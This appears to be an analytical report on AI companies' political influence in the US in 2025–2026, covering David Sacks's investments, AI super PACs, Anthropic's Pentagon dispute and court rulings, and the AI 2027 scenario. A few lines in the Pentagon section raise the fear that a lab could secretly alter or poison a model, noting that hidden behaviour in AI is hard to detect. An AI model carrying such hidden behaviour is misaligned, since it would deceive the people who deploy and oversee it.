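None of the studies would have picked this up. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues looked at connections to senators, and Kalla and Broockman at meetings with House offices. Birhane and colleagues could only count what reporters wrote about. Baumgartner and colleagues warn that their sample probably undercounts issues that involve only an agency or the courts, and that lobbyists might have named a different issue if they were working on something they wanted to keep quiet. The researchers also avoided lobbyists for hire when choosing their issues, because they expected these lobbyists to say little about their clients.

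The difference in difficulty between blocking and obtaining policy is probably smaller when a President decides alone. The status quo survives in Congress partly because many people can each stop a proposal. A President can grant a company something in an afternoon and take something away just as quickly, as Anthropic found in June 2026.

Secrecy might favor the company, because business does best when unopposed and the company's usual opponents don't know there is anything to oppose. But the evidence that business does best unopposed comes from issues like the helicopter funding, which were too dull for anyone to object to. Taking over a leading AI company would divide the President's own staff, as it does in the story, and those officials could argue against the company in private. Access must also matter more when only five people are in the room, but nobody has run an experiment on who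 gets in.

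## Industry advisers, election money and shared ownership, 2025 to 2026

In AI 2027, advisers from the tech industry talk the President out of nationalizing OpenBrain, and readers never learn whether those advisers own shares in the company. Their nearest real counterpart is David Sacks, a venture capitalist who coordinated the White House's AI policy from January 2025 to March 2026 while remaining a partner in a firm that invests in AI. His finances are partly public, so it is possible to ask what effect they had.

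### David Sacks's two jobs

Sacks was an early PayPal executive and co-hosts the technology podcast *All-In*. Trump chose him as AI and crypto "czar" on 5 December 2024 (Lai and Lowenkron, *Trump names David Sacks as White House AI and crypto czar*, 2024). A czar coordinates policy across agencies without running one. Sacks served as a special government employee, a temporary status that lets outside experts work for the government for up to 130 days a year and keep their other jobs. SFist (2025), summarizing a New York Times investigation, reports that he took the post only on condition that he could stay at his firm, Craft Ventures. According to a letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website, he aimed to spend half his time in Washington and half in Silicon Valley.

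Sacks and Craft sold more than $200 million of crypto holdings, at least $85 million of it Sacks's own, according to Weiss (2025), in *U.S. crypto czar’s $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood*. But he kept many AI investments. Federal law makes it a crime for officials to work on matters that affect their own finances unless the government waives the rule. The White House gave Sacks one waiver for crypto in March 2025 and another for AI in June, according to *David Sacks and the blurred lines of government service*. The same article describes how Vultron, an AI startup, announced a $22 million funding round by pointing out that the White House's AI adviser had co-founded one of its investors. Vultron could benefit from his title this way without Sacks doing anything.

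The Times published its investigation of David Sacks on 30 November 2025. It found that he had 708 technology investments, 449 of them in AI companies that his policies could help, according to the newsletter Law4Startups. Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, told Michigan Public (2025) that his waivers were "sham ethics waivers" and compared them to a presidential pardon issued in advance. Sacks replied that the reporters had strung together anecdotes that didn't support their headline, as Ha reported in *New report examines how David Sacks might profit from Trump administration role* (2025). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was among the technology leaders who defended Sacks, according to Fortune (2025).

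The waivers show that Sacks had a financial stake in AI policy, but not that it changed his advice. He wanted light regulation, which would probably have raised the value of his portfolio. He might have wanted it even without those investments, and Trump presumably picked him because they agreed. His portfolio also gave him little reason to protect the leading lab the way the fictional advisers do, because an investor in hundreds of small AI companies gains from cheap models and fierce competition among the labs that sell them.

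One way to look for an adviser's influence is to see what changes when he leaves, as economists did with lobbyists whose senators retired. Sacks told Bloomberg Television on 26 March 2026 that his time as a special government employee was over, Reuters reported. Within about ten weeks, the President had asked labs to submit models for review before release and had talked about taking shares in the labs. A week after that, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic its export letter. These actions were more interventionist than anything the White House did to a lab while Sacks was czar, with the large exception of its fight with Anthropic over military contracts. But much more capable models also appeared that spring, and they could explain the change even if his departure had no effect.

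David Sacks, an investor, left his post as AI and crypto czar but became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, whose members include Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, according to Mitchell (2026), in *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*. This is why later coverage gave him different titles. Fox Business called him a former czar in June 2026, when he warned that too much regulation could make the United States lose its lead over China, and CBS News called him Trump's top AI adviser in September, when he dismissed calls for limits on AI. Officials and executives had competed for the czar's job, but in October the President gave it to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as Duster reported in *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). Clayton also leads a new White House group, the "Super Intelligence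 Force", which coordinates the government's dealings with AI.

### Other moves between government and industry

Sacks's co-chair on the council is Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, who worked for the data company Scale AI between the first and second Trump administrations. Sriram Krishnan, who became a senior White House policy adviser on AI, came from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that backs many AI companies.

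People have also moved from government to the AI labs. Paul Nakasone joined OpenAI's board in June 2024, a few months after retiring as head of the National Security Agency. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, later went to work for Anthropic. A lab that hires a former testing official learns how the government tests, and the officials who remain can see where their colleagues go next. The effect of these moves on any particular decision is almost impossible to isolate. There is also a benign explanation, since few people understand both AI and national security and the labs pay far more than the government does.

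### How Musk lost his access

Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with OpenAI and Anthropic, had a stronger personal claim on President Trump than any other AI executive. He spent more than $250 million to help elect Trump in 2024, then ran the new administration's cost-cutting effort from the White House.

Musk left the government on 30 May 2025 and within days called Trump's main budget bill "a disgusting abomination". On 5 June Trump suggested that the easiest way to save money would be to cancel Musk's subsidies and contracts. Tesla, Musk's car company, lost about $150 billion in market value that day.

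Little came of the threat. The Wall Street Journal reported in July that officials had reviewed the contracts of Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, and concluded that the Pentagon and NASA couldn't do without most of them. That same month the Pentagon gave xAI a contract worth up to $200 million, on the same terms as three other labs. Musk lost his personal influence almost at once, but he kept the influence that came from the government's need for his products. In Kastner's story, the chief executive's hold over the President depends on both kinds of influence, and he never learns which would survive a quarrel.

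### From a request to an executive order

The budget bill that Musk attacked also contained one of the industry's main requests, a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. The House of Representatives passed the bill with this ban in May 2025. In March, OpenAI had asked the White House to shield AI companies from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. Several states were writing their own rules, and a company that sells the same model everywhere has to follow the strictest rules.

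The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the ban. Supporters tried to attach a ban to the annual defense bill in the autumn, but failed again. Members of both parties opposed the ban each time, according to NOTUS. The industry was also split. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued publicly against the ten-year ban, and Anthropic later gave money to a group that opposes freezing state laws "without adequate federal safeguards", as KERA News (2026) reported.

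Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. It also told the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered burdensome, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states that kept them. Michigan Public reported that Sacks had a part in the order. A President can't cancel a state law, so the order relies on lawsuits and the threat of lost funding.

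Some state politicians did not back down. About a week after the order, New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, which requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The White House also pressed a Utah lawmaker to drop an AI bill, and he went on to win his race, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). A single national framework was still the companies' central demand in July 2026, The Next Web (2026) found, and the industry's largest super PAC was still campaigning for one in November.

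The order closely matches what the companies requested, but the White House already disliked AI regulation, so the match is weak evidence that the companies changed the President's mind. Congress is a better test, because the companies needed support there from people who didn't already agree with them. They lost there twice, even though the President and the Republican majorities in both chambers were nominally on their side. One would expect this from the research on lobbying, especially as the opponents included governors and state legislators of both parties. Scenarios in which the White House can grant pre-emption to a favored lab, such as AI 2027, leave out Congress, where the real attempts failed.

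### Two networks of super PACs

After the defeat in the Senate, investors and executives turned to elections. Ordinary lobbying had cost them fairly little. In 2024, according to federal disclosure reports, Meta spent about $24 million on lobbying, OpenAI $1.8 million, Anthropic $0.7 million and the chip maker Nvidia $0.6 million. These totals leave out much of the most important influence, because an executive who occasionally visits the White House doesn't have to register as a lobbyist.

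Leading the Future was modeled on Fairshake, a crypto super PAC that spent heavily in 2024 to reward friendly candidates of both parties and punish hostile ones. Leading the Future started in August 2025 with about $100 million, and by April 2026 it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Public First started a few months after Leading the Future to oppose it. Both networks have one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans.

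| Group | Main backers | Aim | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna | Light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws | Just over $20 million left after the election |
| Public First | Anthropic, $20 million to a linked nonprofit in February 2026; Dario Amodei, $1 million | Stronger safeguards | About $15 million spent on one New York primary |
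| Meta's committees | Meta | Allies in state politics, including Texas and Illinois | $1.9 million spent by June 2026, with $65 million in two idle committees |

The figures for Meta come from the tracker *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, which also lists $30 million in gifts to Public First's nonprofit from undisclosed sources. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic has given the nonprofit money on condition that none of it goes to elections. The condition may not matter much, since money for research or advertising lets a group spend more of its other donors' money on campaigns.

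The side that wants more regulation outspent its opponents, at least in the races themselves. By late June, groups like Public First had spent nearly $28 million and groups like Leading the Future $22 million, according to figures that Fortune (2026) took from the publication Transformer. One lab's money supported AI regulation and another lab's president paid to stop it, so the campaign doesn't fit the familiar picture of companies on one side and the public on the other.

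### The New York primary

The largest contest was the June 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th Congressional District, which covers much of Manhattan. Leading the Future made Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, its first major target and spent more than $8.1 million against him, while Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Sledge, using federal campaign records, puts the two networks' total lower, at $21.3 million, which is still more than 40 percent of what they spent in the primaries.

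Bores lost to Micah Lasher by 39 percent to 35 percent with 85 percent of the votes counted, the Washington Examiner reported in *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026). "I didn’t get in this race to make a point about AI," Bores told supporters that night, adding that some very powerful people had decided to make an example of him.

Leading the Future nominally won this race, despite being outspent by almost two to one. But Lasher had the support of Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman, so the $8.1 million may not have changed the result. If it did, it only changed which supporter of regulation won the seat, because Lasher also campaigned on AI safety and will probably vote much as Bores would have.

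Molly White, a writer who tracks the industry's spending, told Michigan Public for *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that one junior member of Congress would have little effect on AI law and that the groups attacking Bores mainly wanted to send a message to other candidates. If a state legislator in Ohio decides not to write an AI bill because of what happened to Bores, the spending worked, even though election results won't show it. But the attack also made Bores nationally known, and Public First's $15 million showed other candidates that someone might pay to defend them.

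### What the money bought in November

Before the general election, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed in primaries had won and one had lost, while all of Public First's candidates except Bores had won, according to an article on Rep. Lieu's office website. These win rates mostly reflect the groups' choices, because a super PAC can win almost every race by backing candidates who would win anyway. Money was more likely to matter in close races such as Representative Valerie Foushee's primary in North Carolina, where Public First spent $1.6 million and she led by little more than 1,000 votes, as Axios reported in *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026).

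The groups became cautious in the autumn. A week before the election, Sledge found that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, reported that opposition to data centers had become a problem for any candidate the industry helped, and that groups aligned with the industry were spending more on Republicans ($18.5 million) than on Democrats ($11 million).

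The most they spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline." Stan reports that most of the Republicans either network backed in the closest races lost, and on the same night voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress. AI super PACs had spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

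It was a bad year for Republicans generally, so the losses don't prove that AI money hurt the candidates who received it. They do show a limit on election spending that Fairshake had not faced. Most voters in 2024 had no strong feelings about crypto, and its donors could buy advertisements about other subjects without anyone asking who had paid. By 2026, opponents could use a candidate's association with AI companies against them, much as they do in the 2028 election in AI 2027.

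The new Congress will make pre-emption on the industry's terms harder to pass. Congress could still override state laws as part of a bargain that replaces them with strict federal rules. Anthropic might welcome that deal, though Leading the Future's donors might not.

### Where companies want opposite things

AI companies lobby against each other over chip exports as well as state laws. Nvidia earns more if it can sell chips to China, and labs such as Anthropic want the government to restrict those sales so that Chinese labs stay behind. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, met the President in July, and days later the company announced that sales would resume. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of the revenue from those sales.

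Nvidia had the smallest lobbying budget of the four companies in 2024, yet it won a government decision worth billions of dollars. *NYT piece on SF tech mogul provokes wave of anger* reports that the Times investigation of Sacks emphasized his relationship with Huang. Sacks argued that Chinese companies should depend on American chips, a view some officials held for strategic reasons. The government also had power over Nvidia, which probably would not have agreed to give up the 15 percent share of its revenue if it hadn't needed permission.

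A scenario that uses a single company to represent the industry leaves out the rivals who are telling officials the opposite. These disagreements limit what any company can get from Congress, because they give legislators an excuse to do nothing. They matter less in the White House, where one executive reaching the President at the right moment may be enough to get a company what it wants.

### Government shares in the labs

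On 5 June 2026 the President suggested to reporters that the government might take shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, saying "You make them a partnership in this revolution", according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026). That morning Sacks, his former AI czar, had warned that nationalizing AI would speed up a "corporate-government fusion". Unlike the President in AI 2027, the real one endorsed the idea of public ownership.

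The proposal had come partly from OpenAI. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had raised it with the administration in 2025 while urging Congress to pay for AI testing and not to require approval for new models, according to The Next Web's *US officials have discussed taking government stakes in AI companies*. In early July 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5 percent of the company. The talks were at a very early stage and OpenAI hoped other labs would give similar stakes, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). The report came days after Washington had delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6, Tom's Hardware noted, and no other lab had agreed to join. Anthropic stayed out, though it has supported investment accounts that would give the public a share in AI's profits.

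Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a very different plan on 2 June. His bill would make the largest AI companies give half their stock to a public fund, which would get voting rights and board seats. Both plans would make the government a shareholder, but they would have nearly opposite effects on the balance of control between the government and the companies.

The main effect of a 5 percent stake would be on the government's own incentives, because officials who delayed a model would reduce the value of something the government owns. The stake would be too small to control shareholder votes. If OpenAI were worth $1 trillion, the stake would be worth $50 billion, and a delayed release that cut the company's value by a tenth would cost the government $5 billion, or less than $40 for each of about 130 million households. A careful official would ignore a loss of that size if the model were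 dangerous.

A President who sees the price of government-held shares as a measure of his own success may want to protect it for reasons that have little to do with the budget. The government took 9.9 percent of the chip maker Intel in August 2025, and by July 2026 Intel's shares had risen nearly 400 percent. Trump pointed to that deal and said he "should be a stockbroker", according to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026). A government stake in AI labs would add to the labs' structural power by giving Presidents the same reason to protect their share prices. Voters would have it too if the shares went into accounts for American families, as OpenAI's plan might allow.

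Government ownership could also distort competition. If the government owned part of OpenAI and none of Anthropic, every decision about which lab's model to delay would affect its own investment. Giving it an equal share of every lab would remove that bias, but the government would profit from the whole industry's growth and have no financial reason to slow any of it.

Whether a stake would strengthen the government depends on the rights that come with it. Lichtenberg reports a Cato Institute estimate that the administration holds stakes in about 20 private companies, some of them "golden" shares, which typically let the holder veto certain decisions. A golden share in a lab could let officials block a sale or demand information without owning much of the company. A government director on the board would see test results and release plans before officials were briefed on them, which would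 reduce the government's dependence on the lab for information more than a larger holding without a board seat. Sanders's plan includes such rights, but nothing in the reports on OpenAI's offer suggests that the offer did.

One investor in both Anthropic and OpenAI told Axios that the offer looked like a political move to win favor with the administration. If so, the government had the upper hand in July 2026, since companies don't usually offer billions of dollars in shares to officials they already control. But the favor might have outlasted the pressure that prompted the offer, because the President can lift a release restriction at any time, while the government would probably hold its shares for years.

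The Intel purchase relied on the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes semiconductor factories. Axios reports that a similar deal with the labs would probably need a new act of Congress. Altman would then take his 5 percent offer to a Congress run by Democrats, the party Sanders votes with, who could treat it as a starting point for negotiation and ask for board seats.

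## Anthropic and the Pentagon, 2025 to 2026

In July 2026, while OpenAI was discussing a gift of shares to the government, Anthropic was suing the government in two courts. The dispute was over two uses of its model, Claude, that Anthropic would not allow the military. The lawsuits put the government's internal memos and the negotiators' emails on the public record. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts.

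### The contract and its two limits

US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024 through Palantir, a data company that supplies the military. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. By then the Pentagon had been using Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, for several months. Anthropic's terms for these users were looser than its terms for ordinary customers. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without human control.

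Both limits were only contract terms. Once Anthropic delivers a model to a classified system, it can't see what the military asks, change the model or switch it off.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted Claude on its GenAI.mil platform and asked Anthropic to drop every restriction, so that the military and its contractors would have the model for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two limits. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that surveillance law was written without AI's capabilities in mind. He traded drafts with Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, from December until early March, and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

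The government's best argument is that a company shouldn't control military decisions in wartime. In the America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, the attorney Joel Thayer writes that a company may decline the government's business, but can't embed itself in military systems and keep a private veto over lawful operations. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him at a meeting on 4 December that officials would have to call the company in real time for an exception to either limit. That would be a serious burden during a battle. However, Anthropic also proposed contract language disclaiming any role in operational decisions, and it had no technical way to stop a use it disliked.

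### The ultimatum

An official had told reporters in February that the administration would make Anthropic "pay a price" for the standoff, according to Scientific American. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that many other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses.

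Hegseth threatened to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government, and said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Lin later pointed out that the first threat treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential.

Anthropic published Amodei's refusal on 26 February. He wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" accept the demand. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Just over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

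Trump and Hegseth both allowed up to six months for the transition away from Claude, and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic didn't help with it. On 3 March Hegseth signed the formal designation. The next morning, before Anthropic had received it, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Michael and Amodei never signed the contract. Lin thought the officials would probably have made a quiet deal with Anthropic after punishing it in public.

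### OpenAI takes the work

Within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the military. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the deal ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force. But it let the military use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, and its limits relied on existing law and policy. Anthropic argued that existing surveillance law was inadequate, so it wanted limits that would apply even where the law allowed more.

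Amodei told his staff in a memo that the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal was "safety theater". He also wrote that the Pentagon disliked Anthropic for not supporting Trump and for favoring AI regulation. The memo leaked on 4 March, and he apologized for it in a statement Anthropic published the next day.

The rival deal made it much easier for the government to press Anthropic hard. Hegseth could threaten to drop Claude because the military had an alternative, as one would expect when the top labs are only a month or two apart. Employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

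### What each measure did

Anthropic sued on 9 March in San Francisco and in the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit. It needed two cases because Hegseth had used two statutes, and challenges under one of them must go straight to the appeals court.

| Measure | Effect on Anthropic | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act threat | None that is visible, since Anthropic refused anyway | The Pentagon never used the Act |
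| President's order to all agencies | Eight agencies besides the Pentagon ordered staff to drop Claude, most within hours | Lin blocked it in March and again, permanently, in August |
| Boycott by military contractors | Private customers took fright | The government conceded that it had no legal force, and Lin blocked it |
| Section 3252 designation | Shut Claude out of national security systems | Lin blocked it in March and struck it down in August |
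| Section 4713 designation | Shuts Claude out of the Pentagon's systems and its contractors' work for it | The D.C. Circuit left it in force in April and upheld it in September |

The boycott had the weakest legal basis and may have done the most commercial damage. At a hearing on 24 March, the government's lawyer agreed that Hegseth's statement had "absolutely no legal effect at all". When Lin asked why Hegseth had made it, the lawyer said he didn't know.

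By then more than 100 business customers had contacted Anthropic in alarm, according to the *Anthropic vs. DoW preliminary injunction ruling* of 26 March. Three government contractors had ended their contracts or been told to end them, and three deals worth more than $180 million had fallen through shortly before closing. Some customers were also reacting to the designation or the President's post, so the boycott's exact effect is unknown.

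The government had much less leverage through its own purchases. The Pentagon contract was worth at most $100 million a year, and Anthropic had expected several hundred million dollars in annual revenue from the whole public sector. Its finance chief estimated that the measures together could cost the company between hundreds of millions and several billion dollars in 2026, depending on how broadly customers interpreted them. Anthropic had a strong incentive to give the court a high estimate, but losses at the upper end would be possible only if private companies left too.

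Lin's injunction came 17 days after Anthropic sued and 27 days after the President's post. She stopped the government from punishing Anthropic beyond the contract, but wrote in the accompanying order that the Pentagon did not have to use Claude and could move to other suppliers (Lin, 2026). The government appealed without asking for an emergency halt to her order.

By the summer, the government's lawyers were arguing that Anthropic hadn't been hurt much, because its valuation had risen and no agency had yet terminated its contracts. Lin replied that this showed the injunction was working. But the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the Pentagon canceled its contracts with Anthropic in March. It is unclear from the sources which account is right.

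Anthropic's usefulness gave it some protection too, though mostly outside the Pentagon. On 7 April it announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, and offered it for defensive security work. Ten days later Amodei had what Anthropic called productive talks with senior White House officials, and news reports said the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use Mythos. Seven weeks earlier, the President had ordered both agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology permanently. The improved relations didn't lead Hegseth to lift the designation or prevent the Commerce Department's export letter in June.

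### Why two courts disagreed

Section 3252 concerns sabotage and similar subversion by an "adversary". Lin held that a company does neither by openly insisting on contract terms. The government's reasons came from a four-page memo that Michael wrote three days after Hegseth's announcement, although Pentagon regulations assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of an operation. When Anthropic showed that it couldn't, the government argued instead that the company might poison a later version.

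The other statute, section 4713, is broader and covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the statute doesn't require a bad motive. The definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", he wrote, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). He also considered Anthropic's lack of a kill switch irrelevant, because the military will need new versions of Claude and Anthropic trains each one.

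That reasoning applies to every lab, since they all train their own models. The government conceded before Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and relied instead on a loss of trust in Anthropic. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought "manipulate" had to involve deception because it appears in the statute next to words like "sabotage". At the hearing in May, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the government", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

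The two courts also disagreed about motive. Lin found that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment. The Pentagon had worked under the same two limits for about two years and never raised a supply chain concern until the dispute reached the newspapers, and Michael complained in his memo of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The D.C. Circuit majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI safety.

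Part of this conflict is only apparent, because the courts were judging different actions. The majority had to explain only why the Pentagon would stop using Claude, and a contract dispute is a plausible reason for that. Lin also had to explain why the National Endowment for the Arts couldn't use Claude to design a website, or why a defense contractor couldn't use it in a customer service chatbot, and a contract dispute with the Pentagon doesn't explain those restrictions. The findings do conflict on the designations themselves.

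On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Its petition argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The case was still open in late November, and the two sides had not settled.

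In the meantime, the surviving designation may lead contractors to avoid Anthropic's products even where the law doesn't require it. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports that lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely.

### Whether it followed AI 2027

FutureSearch, a forecasting group that contributed to AI 2027's timeline forecasts, compared the scenario with events in April 2026. In the group's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), one forecaster wrote that many predictions "seem scarily close to our reality" and moved his forecast for superhuman coders from 2032 to 2031. Four parallels particularly struck him, though some hold up better than others.

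Anthropic's Pentagon contract is a good match for AI 2027, in which the Pentagon hires OpenBrain in late 2026. Anthropic's agreement came more than a year earlier, and the Pentagon made similar agreements with three other labs.

**The purge of safety sympathizers** is a looser match. In the scenario, OpenBrain removes these employees but stays in the government's favor. FutureSearch argues that the political logic was the same in 2026, when officials treated a commitment to safety as disloyalty, and Hegseth did accuse Anthropic of "betrayal" in his post. But AI 2027 predicted that safety-minded people would lose influence inside a cooperative company, not that a whole company would refuse the government.

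The Defense Production Act appears in both AI 2027 and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, but for nearly opposite purposes. FutureSearch describes the scenario's officials as threatening to use the Act to consolidate AI resources, and writes that the Pentagon "threatened exactly that". In AI 2027, officials consider taking computing power from OpenBrain's weaker rivals and giving it to OpenBrain. Hegseth threatened to use the Act against Anthropic, a leading lab, to change its terms, and offered it nothing in return.

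**The withheld model**, Anthropic's Mythos, matches AI 2027 in one respect. Anthropic said it became good at hacking because it learned to code, much as Agent-1, an early OpenBrain model, does in the scenario. FutureSearch also quotes a line about the later Agent-2, "Model kept internal; knowledge limited to elite silo", but this condenses a longer passage in which OpenBrain cites the model's dangers while mainly wanting it for its own research. Anthropic, by contrast, gave Mythos to about 40 organizations.

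FutureSearch's best point, made in passing, is that OpenAI behaved more like the lab in AI 2027. The scenario assumes that the leading company cooperates, so it fits OpenAI, which signed. AI 2027 also dismisses the courts as too slow, which was about half right. Judge Lin acted within a month, but the D.C. Circuit took six and a half months to rule, which is most of the roughly eight months OpenBrain needs to get from Agent-2 to Agent-4.

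### Punishing a lab and directing it

By December 2026, the Pentagon still hadn't obtained Claude without the two limits, as it had wanted. It had a rival's models, and a designation kept Claude out of its systems. Anthropic kept the limits but lost the Pentagon as a customer, which it had wanted to avoid. Anthropic made its main concession, dropping most of its other restrictions, during ordinary negotiations, and it is not known to have conceded anything more in response to Hegseth's threats.

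The government might still be able to direct a lab, because Hegseth never tried the Defense Production Act, the one power that might have allowed it. Rozenshtein thought it an open question whether the Act could force Anthropic to supply Claude on different terms. But the Pentagon's own case in court gives a reason to doubt that winning would have helped. Its lawyers said they feared that Anthropic could secretly alter a model before delivery to reflect its moral judgments. If that fear is genuine, forcing an unwilling lab to train a new model would make the problem worse, because hidden behavior in an AI model is much harder to find than defects in a product like steel.

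Punishing one lab might still let the government steer others. Henderson warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment. If another lab has since dropped a restriction to avoid a fight, there may be no record of it. OpenAI's deal doesn't show whether the punishment influenced OpenAI, since the company may have wanted the contract on those terms anyway.

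Anthropic was also unusually able to refuse. It had large private revenue, and it told the court that giving up the limits would erode its founding purpose. A lab that depended on defense contracts would probably have signed.

The outcome depended just as much on the government having other suppliers. If Claude had been six months ahead of every other model, as OpenBrain is in some months of AI 2027, banning it would have hurt the military more than Anthropic. Hegseth would then have had to either accept the two limits or test in court what the Defense Production Act allows.

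## Lab briefings and the government's control of model releases in 2026

On 7 April 2026, less than six weeks after President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that several of those agencies wanted. Anthropic considered it better than all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws, and decided not to sell it to the public. Most of what officials knew about the danger came from Anthropic. Within three months the government was deciding when labs could release their best models, but it still depended on the labs to learn what those models could do.

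### What Anthropic told officials about Mythos

Before the announcement, Anthropic briefed the Commerce Department, the federal cybersecurity agency CISA and other senior officials, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* (2026). The National Security Agency (NSA) got access to the model. Anthropic also held briefings in Britain and published a 244-page system card describing the model's abilities and risks, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*.

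Anthropic chose who else could use Mythos. It started with about 40 organizations in Project Glasswing, a program for fixing flaws before attackers found them. In early June it added about 150 more in over 15 countries, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. The Defense Department was an awkward case because it had just designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, but it also includes the NSA.

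Anthropic's main claim was that Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Software makers can check each flaw by reproducing and fixing it, so Anthropic is unlikely to have invented the whole list. It is harder to check how much more dangerous Mythos was than models anyone could already use. The Next Web reported that Stanislav Fort, who founded the security company AISLE, showed that eight much smaller models could detect a bug in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had presented as a frontier discovery. His test weakens that example but casts little doubt on the rest of the list. It would matter even less if he showed the small models the faulty code, because much of the difficulty is in knowing where to look.

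In *Mythos Boosts the Risk of White House-Anthropic Spat* (2026), Bloomberg's editors praised Anthropic for a public-spirited process, while The Next Web called the announcement partly "theatre". Both could be right, because a warning that a product is dangerously powerful also advertises it.

Officials learned about Mythos when Anthropic decided to tell them. By then Anthropic's staff had been using the model for about a month, according to Dave Kasten, a policy commentator quoted in Transformer. Officials outside Washington depended even more on the company for information. A 28 April bulletin from California's Cybersecurity Integration Center, *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), relayed what Anthropic "indicates" and dated the model's release a week after the actual announcement.

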